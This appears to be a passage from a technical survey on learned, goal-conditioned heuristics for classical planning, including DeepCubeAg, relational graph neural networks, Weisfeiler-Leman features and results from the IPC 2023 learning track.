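A user may know which pattern a cube should have without knowing which stickers would produce it. DeepCubeAg therefore accepts goals written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of atoms that satisfy a list of rules. For example, one rule defines a cross on a face as four edge pieces showing the same color on that face.

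The solver generates a candidate set of atoms that satisfies the rules. The program removes atoms one at a time as long as the goal still follows from the rest, which keeps the candidate as general as possible. The network and A* then search for a path to a state that contains the remaining atoms. If the search fails, the program bans the candidate and uses the solver to generate another.

Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal tried this with 100 start states per goal. For the Rubik's Cube, they combined patterns popular with hobbyists, such as the "cup" (a U shape in one color) and the "spot" (a center surrounded by eight stickers of another color). They had not named any of these patterns during training.

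| Goal | Reached | Mean plan length | Candidates tried, mean | Search time, mean (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube: standard solved state | 100% | 24.4 | 1 | 4.4 |
| Cube: crosses on all six faces, matching the centers | 100% | 13.1 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Cube: checkerboards on two opposite faces | 100% | 23.9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Cube: cups on four faces | 100% | 24.3 | 42.5 | 374.1 |
| Cube: a cup opening toward a spot | 100% | 18.0 | 27.7 | 241.1 |
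| Sokoban: no box can move | 100% | 35.2 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| Sokoban: boxes form a larger box | 88% | 33.8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| Sokoban: boxes at the four corners around the agent | 77% | 34.4 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The crosses are the most informative case. A solved cube has a matching cross on every face, so a network that always steered toward the solved state would eventually reach this goal too. But the plans averaged 13.1 moves, about half as many as for the solved state. The search was therefore finding much closer states that also had the crosses, although nobody had specified which states those were.

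These patterns are also a better test of generalization than the random goals, because people chose them for their appearance rather than generating them with the procedure used for the training data. But they still use the same 54 sticker positions and six colors, and any set of sticker colors found on a real cube could in principle have come up in training.

### Goals that cannot be reached

The two cup patterns took minutes because the search failed on most candidates. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal think many of these candidates were impossible. Their rules exclude some impossible cubes, such as those with two stickers of the same piece on opposite faces, but a set of stickers can satisfy these rules and still not appear on any cube that legal moves can produce. Searching each candidate took about 9 seconds, so 42 candidates took more than six minutes.

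The network's output does not reliably show that a goal is impossible. Every training goal came from a state that a random walk had actually reached, so training included no impossible goals. The network still returns a finite estimate for one, and the search uses that estimate until it runs out of time. A pattern database handles this better. If the backward search never reaches an abstract state, no full state that projects to it can reach the goal, so the planner can discard all of them.

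In these experiments, the program stopped searching for a candidate after 50 rounds of search with 1,000 expansions each. It may therefore have banned some candidates that were reachable but needed a longer search.

Sokoban adds another difficulty because a goal may be reachable from one start but not from another. Some pushes cannot be undone, and some levels have too little space. In every failed run, the program had banned all the candidates. Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal show examples of failed starts in which the boxes had too little room. The 88% and 77% may therefore be close to the best possible results, but without a proof that the remaining goals were impossible, we cannot tell how many of the failures were due to the heuristic.

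One remedy would be to train the network on unreachable goals too, with a very high target distance. The program could then skip any candidate whose estimated distance is above a threshold. The threshold would have to be chosen carefully, because if the network overestimates, the program could skip goals that are far away but reachable.

### Goals that say what must not be true

A goal may also exclude something. In slides on DeepCubeAg, Agostinelli, Panta and Khandelwal give the example of a white cross with no yellow stickers on the white face. The solver returns only the atoms for the cross, because those atoms do not require any yellow stickers on that face. The search may then reach a cube that has the cross but also a yellow corner sticker on that face, so it matches all the atoms but fails the goal.

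DeepCubeAg responds by using the solver to find a larger set of atoms that includes the cross, then searching again. This narrows the goal, but the method doesn't use what went wrong to choose the extra atoms. *A Conflict-Driven Approach for Reaching Goals Specified with Negation as Failure* (Agostinelli, 2025) instead uses the conflict to decide how to refine the search, which led to significantly shorter paths and in some cases much faster searches.

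The same goal can also be written without negation, by listing every permitted combination. For the white cross, each of the four corner stickers on the face could have any of five colors, which gives up to 625 combinations, each a separate goal for the network. Agostinelli found that using negation can make the search much more efficient.

### Longer updates and the DeepXube package

When value iteration trains a fixed-goal or goal-conditioned network, each target combines the exact cost of one step with an estimate for the rest of the path. Errors in that estimate carry over to the target.

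*Beyond Single-Step Updates* replaces the single step with a short search. From each sampled state, the program expands a fixed number of states, such as 100. It then updates every expanded state s from the best state ℓ on the edge of the search:

h′(s) = min over ℓ of [C(s, ℓ) + h(ℓ)]

Here C(s, ℓ) is the exact cost of the path from s to ℓ. In one example, the goal is three steps away but the neighbors' estimates are too high, so the single-step target is 6. The short search reaches the goal, where the estimate is zero, and gives the correct target of 3. It also visits states similar to those a real search will visit, which random scrambles may not produce.

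The choice between training with single-step updates and training with short searches matters most in depressions, regions where the heuristic is far too low and a search can get stuck. In one 35-puzzle position, almost all the tiles were in place, but the remaining ones needed many moves. The network trained with single-step updates estimated 3.1 moves, while the networks trained with short searches estimated between 14.6 and 16.3. On Rubik's Cube, with the search expanding one state at a time, the single-step network solved 68.8% of the test cubes within ten minutes, fewer than any of the networks trained with short searches.

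The longer updates did not always account for the advantage. On Rubik's Cube, using the short searches only to choose the training states, while keeping the single-step target, worked better than the full method. The earlier DeepCubeA experiments had also shown no benefit from looking more than one step ahead. On Lights Out, a puzzle about switching off a grid of lights, the single-step network solved at most 13.2% of the instances. The original DeepCubeA had solved them all, so this baseline may be unusually weak.

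All of these tests used one fixed goal per puzzle. DeepXube, a software package Agostinelli released in 2026, supports the same updates for goal-conditioned heuristics and combines them with hindsight experience replay. If a training search fails to reach its goal, the program takes one of the deepest states in the search tree and derives a substitute goal from it. It can adjust the difficulty during training, starting with random walks of at most one step and doubling the limit whenever the search solves half of the problems. Agostinelli's paper describes the software without testing it, so it provides no evidence on whether longer updates help as much when the goal varies.

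DeepXube can take a goal from the end of a random walk, as DeepCubeAg does, or start from a chosen goal and walk backward. Either way, the network trains mostly on pairs of starting points and goals connected by random walks. This works well on Rubik's Cube, where every move can be undone. In domains with many dead ends, most walks may get stuck early, leaving few training examples with goals that require a long, careful plan. Agostinelli suggests rewarding the program for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the training goals cover more of the state space.

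## Encoding state and goal so that one network fits every problem size

DeepCubeAg accepts any pattern on a Rubik's Cube as its goal because every cube has the same 54 stickers. In Blocksworld, the number of possible atoms depends on the number of blocks. With n blocks there are n(n − 1) on atoms, three more atoms for each block (clear, ontable and holding) and one for the empty arm, or (n + 1)² in total. A network with one input slot per atom needs 16 slots for the state and 16 for the goal when there are three blocks, but 25 for each when there are four.

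Adding spare slots for larger problems would not help much, because each slot has its own weights and training on small problems would leave the weights for the extra blocks untrained. Even at a single size, swapping the names b1 and b2 throughout a problem moves the information to different slots without changing any distance, so the network would have to learn the same thing again for each naming.

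A relational encoding represents the problem as a graph. Each object is a node and each true atom links the objects in it, so on(b3, b2) links b3 to b2, while clear(b3) is attached to b3 alone. Goal atoms are also links, but they have separate predicates. The goal on(b1, b2) becomes on_g(b1, b2), which stays in the graph throughout the search because no action changes it. Changing the goal replaces only the goal links. Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies*, credit the use of separate goal predicates to work from 2004.

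### One round of message passing

A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each node and updates it from the node's neighbors. Its weights belong to predicates or types of link instead of individual objects, so the same weights work for three blocks or three hundred. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs*, use a version that several later designs build on. If fᵢ(o) is the vector of object o after i rounds, the next round has three steps:

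1. For every atom q = p(o₁, …, oₘ), a small network for the predicate p computes one message for each object in the atom: (m₁, …, mₘ) = MLP_p(fᵢ(o₁), …, fᵢ(oₘ)).
2. Every object combines the messages from all the atoms that contain it: a(o) = agg{messages to o}.
3. Another small network updates the object's vector: fᵢ₊₁(o) = MLP_U(fᵢ(o), a(o)).

After L rounds, the readout turns the vectors into one number for the whole state:

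V(s) = MLP₂(Σ MLP₁(f_L(o))), summed over all objects o

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is an ordinary network with a fixed number of inputs. It can handle an atom because each predicate has a fixed number of arguments. The order of the arguments matters, since on(b3, b2) and on(b2, b3) mean different things. The atoms have no order, and an object may appear in any number of them, so the function agg has to accept any number of messages and give the same result whatever their order. Sums, averages and maximums all meet these requirements. Ståhlberg and colleagues use a smooth approximation of the maximum.

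### A three-block example

Hand-picked functions make the arithmetic easy to follow. Take the tower with b3 on b2 on b1, and give each block a pair of numbers (a, m). The number a counts the blocks found above it so far, and m is 1 if the block appears in a goal atom. All pairs start at (0, 0), and the functions are:

- on(x, y) sends (a(x) + 1, 0) to y and (0, 0) to x.
- on_g(x, y) sends (0, 1) to both blocks.
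- All other atoms send (0, 0).
- The largest value received in each position replaces the old one.
- The readout takes the largest a among the blocks with m = 1, doubles it and adds 2.

The readout counts two actions for removing each block that is in the way and two for building the goal. It is exact when the goal is a single `on` atom that is not yet true, both of the atom's blocks are in the same tower, and the arm is empty.

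In round 1 with the goal on(b1, b2), block b1 receives the messages (1, 0) from the atom on(b2, b1), (0, 0) from ontable(b1) and (0, 1) from on_g(b1, b2), so its new pair is (1, 1). The table also shows what happens when the goal changes to on(b2, b3).

| | Start | Goal on(b1, b2), round 1 | Goal on(b1, b2), round 2 | Goal on(b2, b3), round 1 | Goal on(b2, b3), round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
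| b1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| b2 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| b3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Readout | | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

After one round, the estimate for the original goal is 4, which is too low because b1's pair counts b2 but not b3. The second round raises it to the correct value of 6. The new goal changes only the second numbers of b1 and b3, and the estimate falls to 4, which is correct for that goal. The same functions work for both goals and would also work on a tower of ten blocks, but counting everything above the bottom block would take nine rounds.

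Nobody assigns meanings to the numbers in a trained network. Ståhlberg and colleagues use a vector of 64 numbers for each object and run 30 rounds. Information about the state and the goal mixes over these rounds, so a single new goal atom can change the vectors of many objects.

Ståhlberg and colleagues also changed what the network has to learn. As in value iteration, exact distances satisfy V(s) = 1 + min V(s′) over the successors s′ of s. But finding shortest Blocksworld plans is NP-hard, so a network is unlikely to compute exact distances for large problems. They therefore mainly penalize values below 1 + min V(s′), with extra terms that keep V(s) between the true distance and twice that distance. If no state's value is below 1 + min V(s′), every non-goal state has a successor whose value is at least 1 lower, so always moving to the successor with the lowest value reaches the goal without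 search.

### Designs built around actions

Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced Action Schema Networks (ASNets) in 2018. An ASNet has a unit for every atom and every action, arranged in alternating layers. The unit for unstack(b3, b2) connects to the atoms in that action's preconditions and effects, and it shares its weights with the units for all other unstack actions. The network outputs a probability for each action, so it is a general policy, not a heuristic. Its structure follows the rules of the domain closely, but its size grows with the number of actions. For the largest Childsnack instance, each action layer would need more than 46 million units.

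STRIPS-HGN (Shen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2020) was designed to work even in domains it had not been trained on, so its weights cannot be tied to particular predicates or action schemas. It represents a problem as a hypergraph whose nodes are atoms. Each action is a hyperedge, a link with any number of ends, that joins the action's preconditions to the atoms it adds. *Learning Domain-Independent Heuristics for Grounded and Lifted Planning* (Chen, Thiébaux and Trevizan, 2024) lists four weaknesses. The hypergraph leaves out delete effects, so the network cannot learn true distances. The network's output depends on the order of a node's neighbors. It assumes a limit on the number of preconditions and effects, and discards some links to stay within that limit. It must also build the entire hypergraph, which is impractical for large problems.

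Their own planner, GOOSE, offers three graphs. Two of them still contain a node for every action, but with labeled links, including links for what an action deletes. The third is "lifted", meaning it contains the action schemas instead of all the actions they generate. It has nodes for objects, predicates, schemas and the atoms in the state or goal. To mark an object's position among an atom's arguments, GOOSE gives each position a different fixed random vector, so an atom can have any number of arguments. The weights belong to types of link, such as "precondition", which every domain has.

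The lifted graph is smaller but loses information. Chen and colleagues prove that message passing on the two larger graphs can imitate h-max and h-add, with one layer updating the actions and the next updating the atoms. On the lifted graph, no choice of weights can do this for every problem.

In 2021, Karia and Srivastava instead kept the input at a fixed length regardless of the number of objects by grouping objects that share properties and describing the groups. Their networks also work without action schemas, so they suit problems that come only with a simulator. However, the input no longer distinguishes between objects in the same group.

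### Counting colors instead of training a network

*Return to Tradition* (Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux, 2024) replaces the neural network with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm, also known as color refinement. Every node starts with a color for its type, and each round gives it a new color that stands for its old color and those of its neighbors:

cⱼ(v) = hash(cⱼ₋₁(v), {cⱼ₋₁(u) for every neighbor u of v})

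Repeated colors in the braces count separately. This procedure is message passing without learned parameters. The program counts the nodes of each color and uses classical regression to predict the heuristic value from the counts, for example as a weighted sum.

The nodes are the objects and atoms, and an atom's starting color shows whether it is an unmet goal, a goal already met or a true atom that is not a goal. In the three-block tower with the goal on(b1, b2), b1's color after one round encodes that b1 is on the table and under another block, and that an unmet goal requires it to be on top of a block. If the goal changes to on(b2, b3), the colors of all three blocks change. The regression has weights only for colors that occurred in training, so the heuristic ignores any new colors that a sufficiently unusual goal produces.

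Weisfeiler-Leman features are quick to compute, and more detailed ones are not necessarily better. *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) studied a million settings and found that the best ones keep the model small and fast rather than as expressive as possible. *Symmetry-Invariant Novelty Heuristics via Unsupervised Weisfeiler-Leman Features* (2025) reports that researchers have also extended the features to problems with numbers, random outcomes and sets of actions.

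| Design | What it represents | What the weights belong to | Intended for unseen domains | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASNets | all atoms and actions | predicates and action schemas | no | action probabilities |
| STRIPS-HGN | all atoms, linked by actions | one set for all actions | yes | heuristic |
| Karia and Srivastava's networks | groups of similar objects | input slots for groups | no | heuristic |
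| Relational GNN of Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner | objects, linked by atoms | predicates | no | values to follow without search |
| GOOSE, lifted graph | objects, atoms, predicates and schemas | types of link | yes | heuristic |
| Weisfeiler-Leman features | objects and atoms | colors | no | heuristic |

### Smaller graphs and lookahead

The same state can produce graphs of very different sizes, depending on the encoding. In *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners*, Horčík, Šír and colleagues (2025) compared the main encodings and found that the smallest worked best in search, mainly because it was fast to evaluate. Its nodes are the objects, and two objects are linked if they appear in the same atom. On large training instances of Rovers, a domain about planetary exploration, this encoding had an average of 35 nodes and 325 links. Using atoms as the nodes, and linking those that share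 an object, gave 261 nodes and about 37,800 links.

The small graph's links have no direction, so it represents the goals on(b1, b2) and on(b2, b1) the same way. In the three-block tower, one of these goals is six actions away and the other is already true. Benchmark goals often describe whole towers, and if they also specify which block is on the table or clear, that information restores the direction. A heuristic trained on such goals could still fail on a goal with a single on atom.

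*Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (2026) encodes a state and its successor in one graph. Networks usually process the two separately and combine the results only in the readout, so message passing cannot compare them. With both in the same graph, the vectors for the successor's objects can reflect what the action changed. A more compact version includes only the action's name and arguments, but the network then has to infer the action's effects.

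### Goals with numbers

Some planning problems involve quantities such as fuel, and a goal may require a quantity x to be at least 5. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) adds the current values to the nodes, along with each numeric goal's error, which is how far the goal is from being met. If x is 3, changing the goal from x ≥ 5 to x ≥ 50 raises the error from 2 to 47.

*Learning Heuristic Functions with Graph Neural Networks for Numeric Planning* (Borelli, Gerevini and colleagues, 2026) extends the relational GNN instead. Each numeric condition becomes a link, and its message function receives the current values of its variables as well as the objects' vectors. Conditions of the same form share one function, so 3x(o1) + 4y(o2) ≤ 0 and 2x(o3) − y(o4) ≥ 5 use the same weights. However, the paper's formula for the message includes neither the coefficients nor the threshold. If x is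 3, the goals x ≥ 5 and x ≥ 50 are both unmet, so the formula would give them the same message.

A message function also needs a fixed number of inputs, which is a problem if the goal is a weighted sum over all the farms in an instance. Borelli and colleagues split such a goal into overlapping pairs (farms 1 and 2, farms 2 and 3, and so on). The pairs keep all the goal's objects connected, although they are not mathematically equivalent to the original goal.

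### Two states with different distances and the same value

Some problems look identical to every network of this kind. Horčík and Šír (2024), in *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains*, give an example with six blocks. The goal is on(c, a) and on(c′, a′), and the two states are:

| | Tower 1, top to bottom | Tower 2, top to bottom | Actions to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| State S | c, b, a | c′, b′, a′ | 12 |
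| State S′ | c, b, a′ | c′, b′, a | 10 |

In S, the arm has to put c on the table because b covers a, then move b to the table and put c on a. This takes six actions, and the other tower takes six more, so S needs twelve. In S′, the arm can first take c and b off a′ with four actions, then move c′ straight from its own tower onto a′ with two. Moving b′ to the table and c onto a takes another four, so S′ needs only ten.

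Color refinement gives S and S′ the same colors. In each state, two blocks are on the table, two are in the middle and two are on top, and each top block has a goal link to a bottom block. The stacking and goal links together form two triangles in S and one hexagon in S′, but each block has the same kinds of neighbors in both states. Later rounds don't distinguish the states either, because the neighbors' own neighbors also match.

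If color refinement doesn't distinguish two states, a message-passing network can't either, whatever its weights and number of rounds. It therefore has to give S and S′ the same value, and the value that minimizes the largest error is 11. Ståhlberg and colleagues fill half of each object's initial vector with random numbers, which partly gets around this limit by making otherwise identical objects differ. This can make a network more expressive for problems of a fixed size, but the researchers were aiming at problems of any size.

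The same limit can be stated in C₂, which is first-order logic with only two variable names and with counting quantifiers such as "there are at least three". A formula may reuse a name, so C₂ can express that a chain of any given length exists. It cannot express that b is on a, c is on b and c is on a in the goal, because that requires three names at once. Conversely, for any given size, there is a network that separates every pair of graphs up to that size that C₂ can distinguish.

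### How often this matters

Drexler and colleagues checked all reachable states of many small instances in 18 domains. In 11 domains, color refinement separated every pair of states that differed by more than the names of objects. In the other seven, it failed to separate some pairs with different distances to the goal. One such pair, from Logistics, has the same triangles and hexagon as the six blocks. Each of two cities has a truck with one package in it. Delivering the packages takes two unloading actions if both are already in the right city, but eight actions if they are in each other's cities and have to be flown.

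Such pairs were rare. In standard Blocksworld, Drexler and colleagues found 27 pairs with different goal distances among about 110,000 distinct states, and networks trained on this domain can generalize well. But changing the goal can make more pairs cause problems, because two states that the network cannot distinguish may be equally far from the current goal but at different distances from another.

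Marking each goal atom as true or false in the current state fixes some cases. In Ferry, a domain about transporting cars by boat, the network could not distinguish a state with two cars at their destinations from one with the cars swapped. It saw separate at and at_g links but could not check whether both referred to the same car and place. Marking removed all conflicts in Ferry and all conflicts between states with different distances in Blocksworld, but some conflicts remained in four domains. *Return to Tradition* includes these marks in its starting colors. They do not help with the six-block pair, because both goal atoms are false in both states.

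A stronger version of color refinement, which works on pairs of objects, found no conflicts in any of the 18 domains. Horčík and Šír tested a graph based on the same idea. In Sokoban, it reduced the average number of state pairs with different distances but the same output from 645 per instance with the object graph to 1. Evaluating an instance took 11.7 seconds on average across all domains, ten times as long as with the object graph. The encoding is impractical for large states because the number of object pairs grows with the square of the number of objects.

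The limits are more severe for a heuristic meant to work in every domain. Chen and colleagues describe two problems with the same two goal atoms, and in both problems two different actions can achieve each atom. In the first problem, the goal atoms require different preparatory steps, so the shortest plan has four actions. In the second, either preparatory step is enough for both atoms, so the shortest plan has three. All three GOOSE graphs give the same colors for both problems. In larger versions, the shortest plans have n² and 2n − 1 actions (100 and 19 for n = 10), so no network on these graphs can stay within a fixed error on all planning problems. This does not rule out accurate heuristics within a single domain.

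### How far information travels

Information moves only one link per round, so a network with 30 rounds cannot measure a distance of more than 30 links between two objects. It can detect that a path of up to 60 links exists, because signals from both ends can meet in the middle. The network can fail even at clearing a block if far more than 30 others are on top of it. Adding rounds helps in principle, but makes the network slower and harder to train. Chen and colleagues found that the lifted version of GOOSE solved a quarter fewer problems with 16 layers than with 8.

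Ståhlberg and colleagues instead added derived atoms, facts that a program computes from the state before the network processes it. In Blocksworld, above(x, y) could link a block directly to every block beneath it. In Logistics, they added atoms that link a package inside a truck to its city, a relation that would otherwise take three variables to express.

Ståhlberg and colleagues also tested a version of Spanner in which the worker can walk back along the corridor. Adding a link from each location to every later one let the network find the distance to the exit by counting links in a single round, and the network worked best with only two layers. But in a corridor with 100 locations, these links can add as many as 10,000 atoms to every state. This slowed training and testing so much that they replaced the longest test corridors with ones of at most 50 locations.

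## Results on unseen goals and larger problems

A relational network can process problems of any size, but its estimates may still be useless on large ones. The usual test is the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each test instance has its own objects, initial state and goal, and about two thirds of the test instances have more objects than any training instance in their domain.

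### The 2023 competition benchmark

The track has ten domains. For each domain, Seipp and Segovia-Aguas (2023), in *IPC 2023*, list about 99 easy training instances and 90 test instances, 30 each of easy, medium and hard. According to IPC (2023), the competition's website, entrants did not know the domains in advance. They submitted one program that learns and another that plans, and the organizers ran both, so nobody could tune a planner to a domain by hand.

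Test problems are typically much larger than training problems. Blocksworld grows from 29 blocks to 488, Ferry from 25 objects to 1,461, and Sokoban from an 11 × 11 grid with 3 boxes to a 99 × 99 grid with 79 boxes. The longest example plan for Sokoban has 22 steps in training and 10,546 in testing.

Finding some plan is nevertheless easy in most of these domains. Seipp and Segovia-Aguas give short strategies for them, such as taking apart and rebuilding the towers in Blocksworld. A network that learns such a strategy can handle 488 blocks without search. Sokoban is the exception because no fast method solves it in general.

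The domains also differ in how much the goal varies. In Blocksworld, the towers to build differ from problem to problem, but in Floortile the robots always have to paint a checkerboard, and in Spanner the worker always has to tighten all the loose nuts. Success in Floortile or Spanner is therefore mostly evidence of how well a method handles larger problems.

In the 2023 competition, no learning system outscored LAMA, a general-purpose planner from 2010 that combines h-FF with a count of unreached landmarks and does no learning. A planner earned up to one point per test instance, depending on the quality of its plan. LAMA scored 517.6 out of 900, and the best learning system, which won the competition, scored 508.5. Muninn, which used the relational GNN of Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, scored 226.3, but it was designed for graphics processors and the competition had none.

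### Learning from the network's own searches

Aichmüller and colleagues train a relational GNN to estimate Q(s, a), the cost of reaching the goal from state s if the next action is a. Each applicable action has its own node in the input graph, so one pass through the network scores all of them. The network starts with no useful knowledge, and training repeats five steps:

1. Choose a training instance.
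2. Search it for up to 60 seconds with weighted A*, always following up the state and action with the lowest g(s) + 2Q(s, a).
3. If the search reaches the goal, go back along the path and record how many actions remained at each step.
4. If an action leads to a state where no action applies, record a large fixed cost for it.
5. Adjust the network toward the targets from this and earlier searches.

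For most actions, the target is the value iteration target, 1 + min Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state. On a solved path, the target is the smaller of this number and the recorded cost. Suppose the search found a plan with 5 actions left, but the network's estimates for the next state give a target of 9. The target becomes 5, because the plan shows that 9 is too high. If the estimates give 3, the target stays at 3, because a shorter plan may exist.

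The program chooses the next instance based on how earlier searches went. It picks most often from instances it has solved with some wasted expansions, less often from those where it expanded only the states on the solution path, and least often from those it has never solved. Instances with wasted expansions are the most useful for training because they provide a plan and show where the estimates were misleading.

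Aichmüller and colleagues removed three of these components in turn and trained five networks for each version. Without search at test time, the complete method solved an average of 59% of instances across the ten domains. The average fell to 58% without dead-end penalties, 54% without the preference among instances, and 50% without the bounds from solved paths. In Spanner, removing the bounds cut coverage from 97% to 36%.

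Results also varied a lot between training runs. On Blocksworld the five complete networks averaged 83%, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The main results come from the best of five runs, chosen on separate validation instances.

### Two other sources of training data

Supervised training takes its targets from a planner that has already solved the training instances, usually optimally. Optimal solutions give exact targets, but the training set is limited to small instances that the planner can solve. The method of Aichmüller and colleagues needs no such planner, but an uninformed search must find the goal in at least a few instances before the method has any solved paths to learn from.

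Hindsight replay avoids this problem by treating a failed attempt as a success at some other goal. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) compares three ways of choosing that goal. Suppose the original goal is a tower with b1 on b2, b2 on b3 and b3 on b4, and there are other blocks on the table.

- State replay uses the complete final state as the new goal, including facts that have nothing to do with the tower.
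- Propositional replay keeps the largest part of the original goal that the attempt achieved, such as on(b2, b3).
- Lifted replay also accepts the same structure built from different blocks. If the attempt put b7 on b9, the new goal is on(b7, b9).

Lifted replay preserves the connections between goals, so it does not count two separate stacks as part of a single tower. As the network improves, its attempts achieve larger parts of the goal, so the training goals become harder without anyone scheduling the increase.

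Ståhlberg and Geffner tested networks without search on 1,500 instances, all larger than the training instances. Networks trained with propositional replay solved 82.4%, those with lifted replay 78.6% and those with state replay 51.0%, while LAMA solved 80.8%. In the maze problems, the goal is a single location, so propositional replay had no smaller part of the goal to use instead. It found no successful path in 120 hours of training. Lifted replay relabeled the goal as the location the agent had reached, and learned to solve every test maze.

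In two domains, relabeling failed to teach the networks something they needed. In Delivery, a truck that holds one package has to bring several packages to the same place. Random attempts almost never deliver two, so the networks learned to deliver one and stop. Lifted replay solved only 12% of the test instances. In Childsnack, an attempt can use up the gluten-free ingredients while some children with allergies are still waiting. Hindsight replay counts this attempt as a success at feeding the other children, so the network never learns to avoid the dead end.

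On the same data, the search-based method solved 93% of Delivery problems and 79% of Childsnack problems, where lifted replay solved 56%. For this comparison, Aichmüller and colleagues used some additional test instances to choose among their trained networks, which gives their method an advantage. That advantage alone is unlikely to explain the large gap in Delivery.

### Coverage on the ten domains

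The table gives the percentage of 90 test instances solved. The first two columns use the same network from Aichmüller and colleagues. Without search, the planner takes the action with the lowest estimated cost at every step. The last three columns repeat published results, so the time limits and hardware may differ. Distincter, by Bai, Thiébaux and Trevizan, is a GNN-guided search that discards states and actions that look equivalent.

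| Domain | Network, no search | Network, weighted A* | Lifted replay | LAMA | Weisfeiler-Leman features | Horčík and colleagues' encoding | Distincter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100 | 79 | 98 | 61 | 73 | 59 | 98 |
| Childsnack | 41 | 29 | 40 | 40 | 52 | – | 71 |
| Ferry | 87 | 77 | 100 | 78 | 73 | 66 | 92 |
| Floortile | 20 | 28 | 0 | 13 | 3 | 32 | 2 |
| Miconic | 100 | 98 | 90 | 100 | 98 | 68 | 100 |
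| Rovers | 24 | 11 | 32 | 79 | 50 | 33 | 47 |
| Satellite | 61 | 33 | 56 | 100 | 57 | 40 | 53 |
| Sokoban | 14 | 32 | 8 | 44 | 37 | 30 | 36 |
| Spanner | 100 | 27 | 97 | 33 | 71 | 59 | 100 |
| Transport | 73 | 57 | 96 | 77 | 56 | 39 | 56 |
| Average | 62 | 47 | 62 | 63 | 57 | – | 66 |

The network solved every instance of Blocksworld, Miconic and Spanner without search, including the Blocksworld instance with 488 blocks. This is strong evidence that a learned estimate can carry over to both new goals and much larger problems at once. But on average the network did no better than LAMA, which needs no training. The two have very different strengths. LAMA solved only a third of the Spanner instances, where delete relaxation ignores the fact that spanners are used up, but it solved 79% of Rovers and all of Satellite, compared with 24% and 61% for the network.

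Aichmüller and colleagues attribute the failures on Rovers and Satellite to limits on what message passing can distinguish. They also tried replacing weighted A* during training with the tree search from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The resulting networks solved 73% of the Spanner problems and none in six other domains, although a larger search budget might have helped.

These figures count plans of any length. Optimal planning is much harder on large instances. LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues' system with proved heuristics, solved 53 of the 595 test tasks that had more objects than any training task in their domain.

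### Why search made some results worse

Adding weighted A* reduced coverage from 100% to 79% in Blocksworld and from 100% to 27% in Spanner, even though search usually compensates for errors in a heuristic. Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons for the drop.

One reason search fails on large instances is the number of actions. Each new state adds many actions to the open list, whereas without search the planner picks one action and discards the others. Each search was limited to 10,000 expansions or one hour, and failed searches ran out of time more often than they ran out of expansions. In Spanner, the instances solved with search had plans averaging 14 steps, compared with 216 without search, so search solved only the small ones.

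The other reason is that the network ranks the actions in one state well but is bad at comparing states that are far apart. Suppose a problem needs 200 actions, and the network estimates 190 for an untried action at the start. After 100 correct actions, it estimates 150 for the best next action and 152 for the second best, when the true value for the best is 100. A planner without search still picks the right action, because only the order matters. Weighted A* with a weight of 2 adds the number of actions taken so far to twice the estimate. This gives 100 + 2 × 150 = 400 for the best next action and 0 + 2 × 190 = 380 for the untried one, so the search goes back to the start. With the correct estimate of 100, the best next action would have scored 300, and the search would have continued from there.

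The input contributes to this weakness. All the actions in a state appear in the same graph, so the network can compare them directly, but two distant states never appear together. On training instances, the estimates eventually became good enough for search to expand few states beyond those on the solution path. On larger instances, the comparison between states deteriorated faster than the ranking of actions within each state.

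In Sokoban, search raised coverage from 14% to 32%. A wrong push can make the goal unreachable, and a planner that has discarded the alternatives cannot recover, but weighted A* keeps them on its open list. In Floortile, where robots can block themselves with their own paint, coverage rose from 20% to 28%.

Aichmüller and colleagues also ran h-FF in the same program with the same limits. It averaged 39% across the ten domains, compared with 47% for the learned heuristic. On the Blocksworld instances that both solved, the learned heuristic needed 29 expansions for plans of 29 steps, while h-FF needed 2,159. On Satellite, the learned heuristic needed 234 expansions and h-FF needed 24. h-FF, which needs no training, would therefore be the better choice for a new goal in Satellite.

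### Fixed-size puzzles and PushWorld

On puzzles of fixed size, search was almost always worth using. In Sokoban with a 10 × 10 grid and four boxes, the network solved 681 of 1,000 test instances without search and all 1,000 with weighted A*. In The Witness, a puzzle about drawing a path through a grid, the network solved 667 without search and all 1,000 with search.

Aichmüller and colleagues' heuristic averaged 207 expansions on Sokoban, compared with 3,298 for an earlier heuristic. Part of this gap is due to batch size, because the earlier program expanded 32 states at a time. With the same batch size, their average rose to 972, so the new heuristic needed about a third as many expansions as the earlier one, instead of about a sixteenth.

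On the 24-puzzle, training never found a solution, so the network learned nothing useful and solved none of the test instances. Lifted replay also failed. Two earlier methods, which increased the search budget after each failure and used smaller, faster networks that accept only one puzzle size, solved all 1,000 instances. DeepCubeA avoids the problem of finding no solutions during training by scrambling backward from the goal.

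Aichmüller and colleagues studied a different kind of transfer using PushWorld, a relative of Sokoban with irregular shapes and movable obstacles. They trained on computer-generated levels and tested on harder levels designed by people.

| Method | Generated levels solved, of 200 | Hand-designed levels solved, of 63 | Mean expansions, hand-designed | Mean time, hand-designed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
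| Network, no search | 93 | 5 | 24 | 8 s |
| Network, weighted A* | 200 | 48 | 3,800 | 576 s |
| LAMA | 200 | 60 | 118,000 | 41 s |

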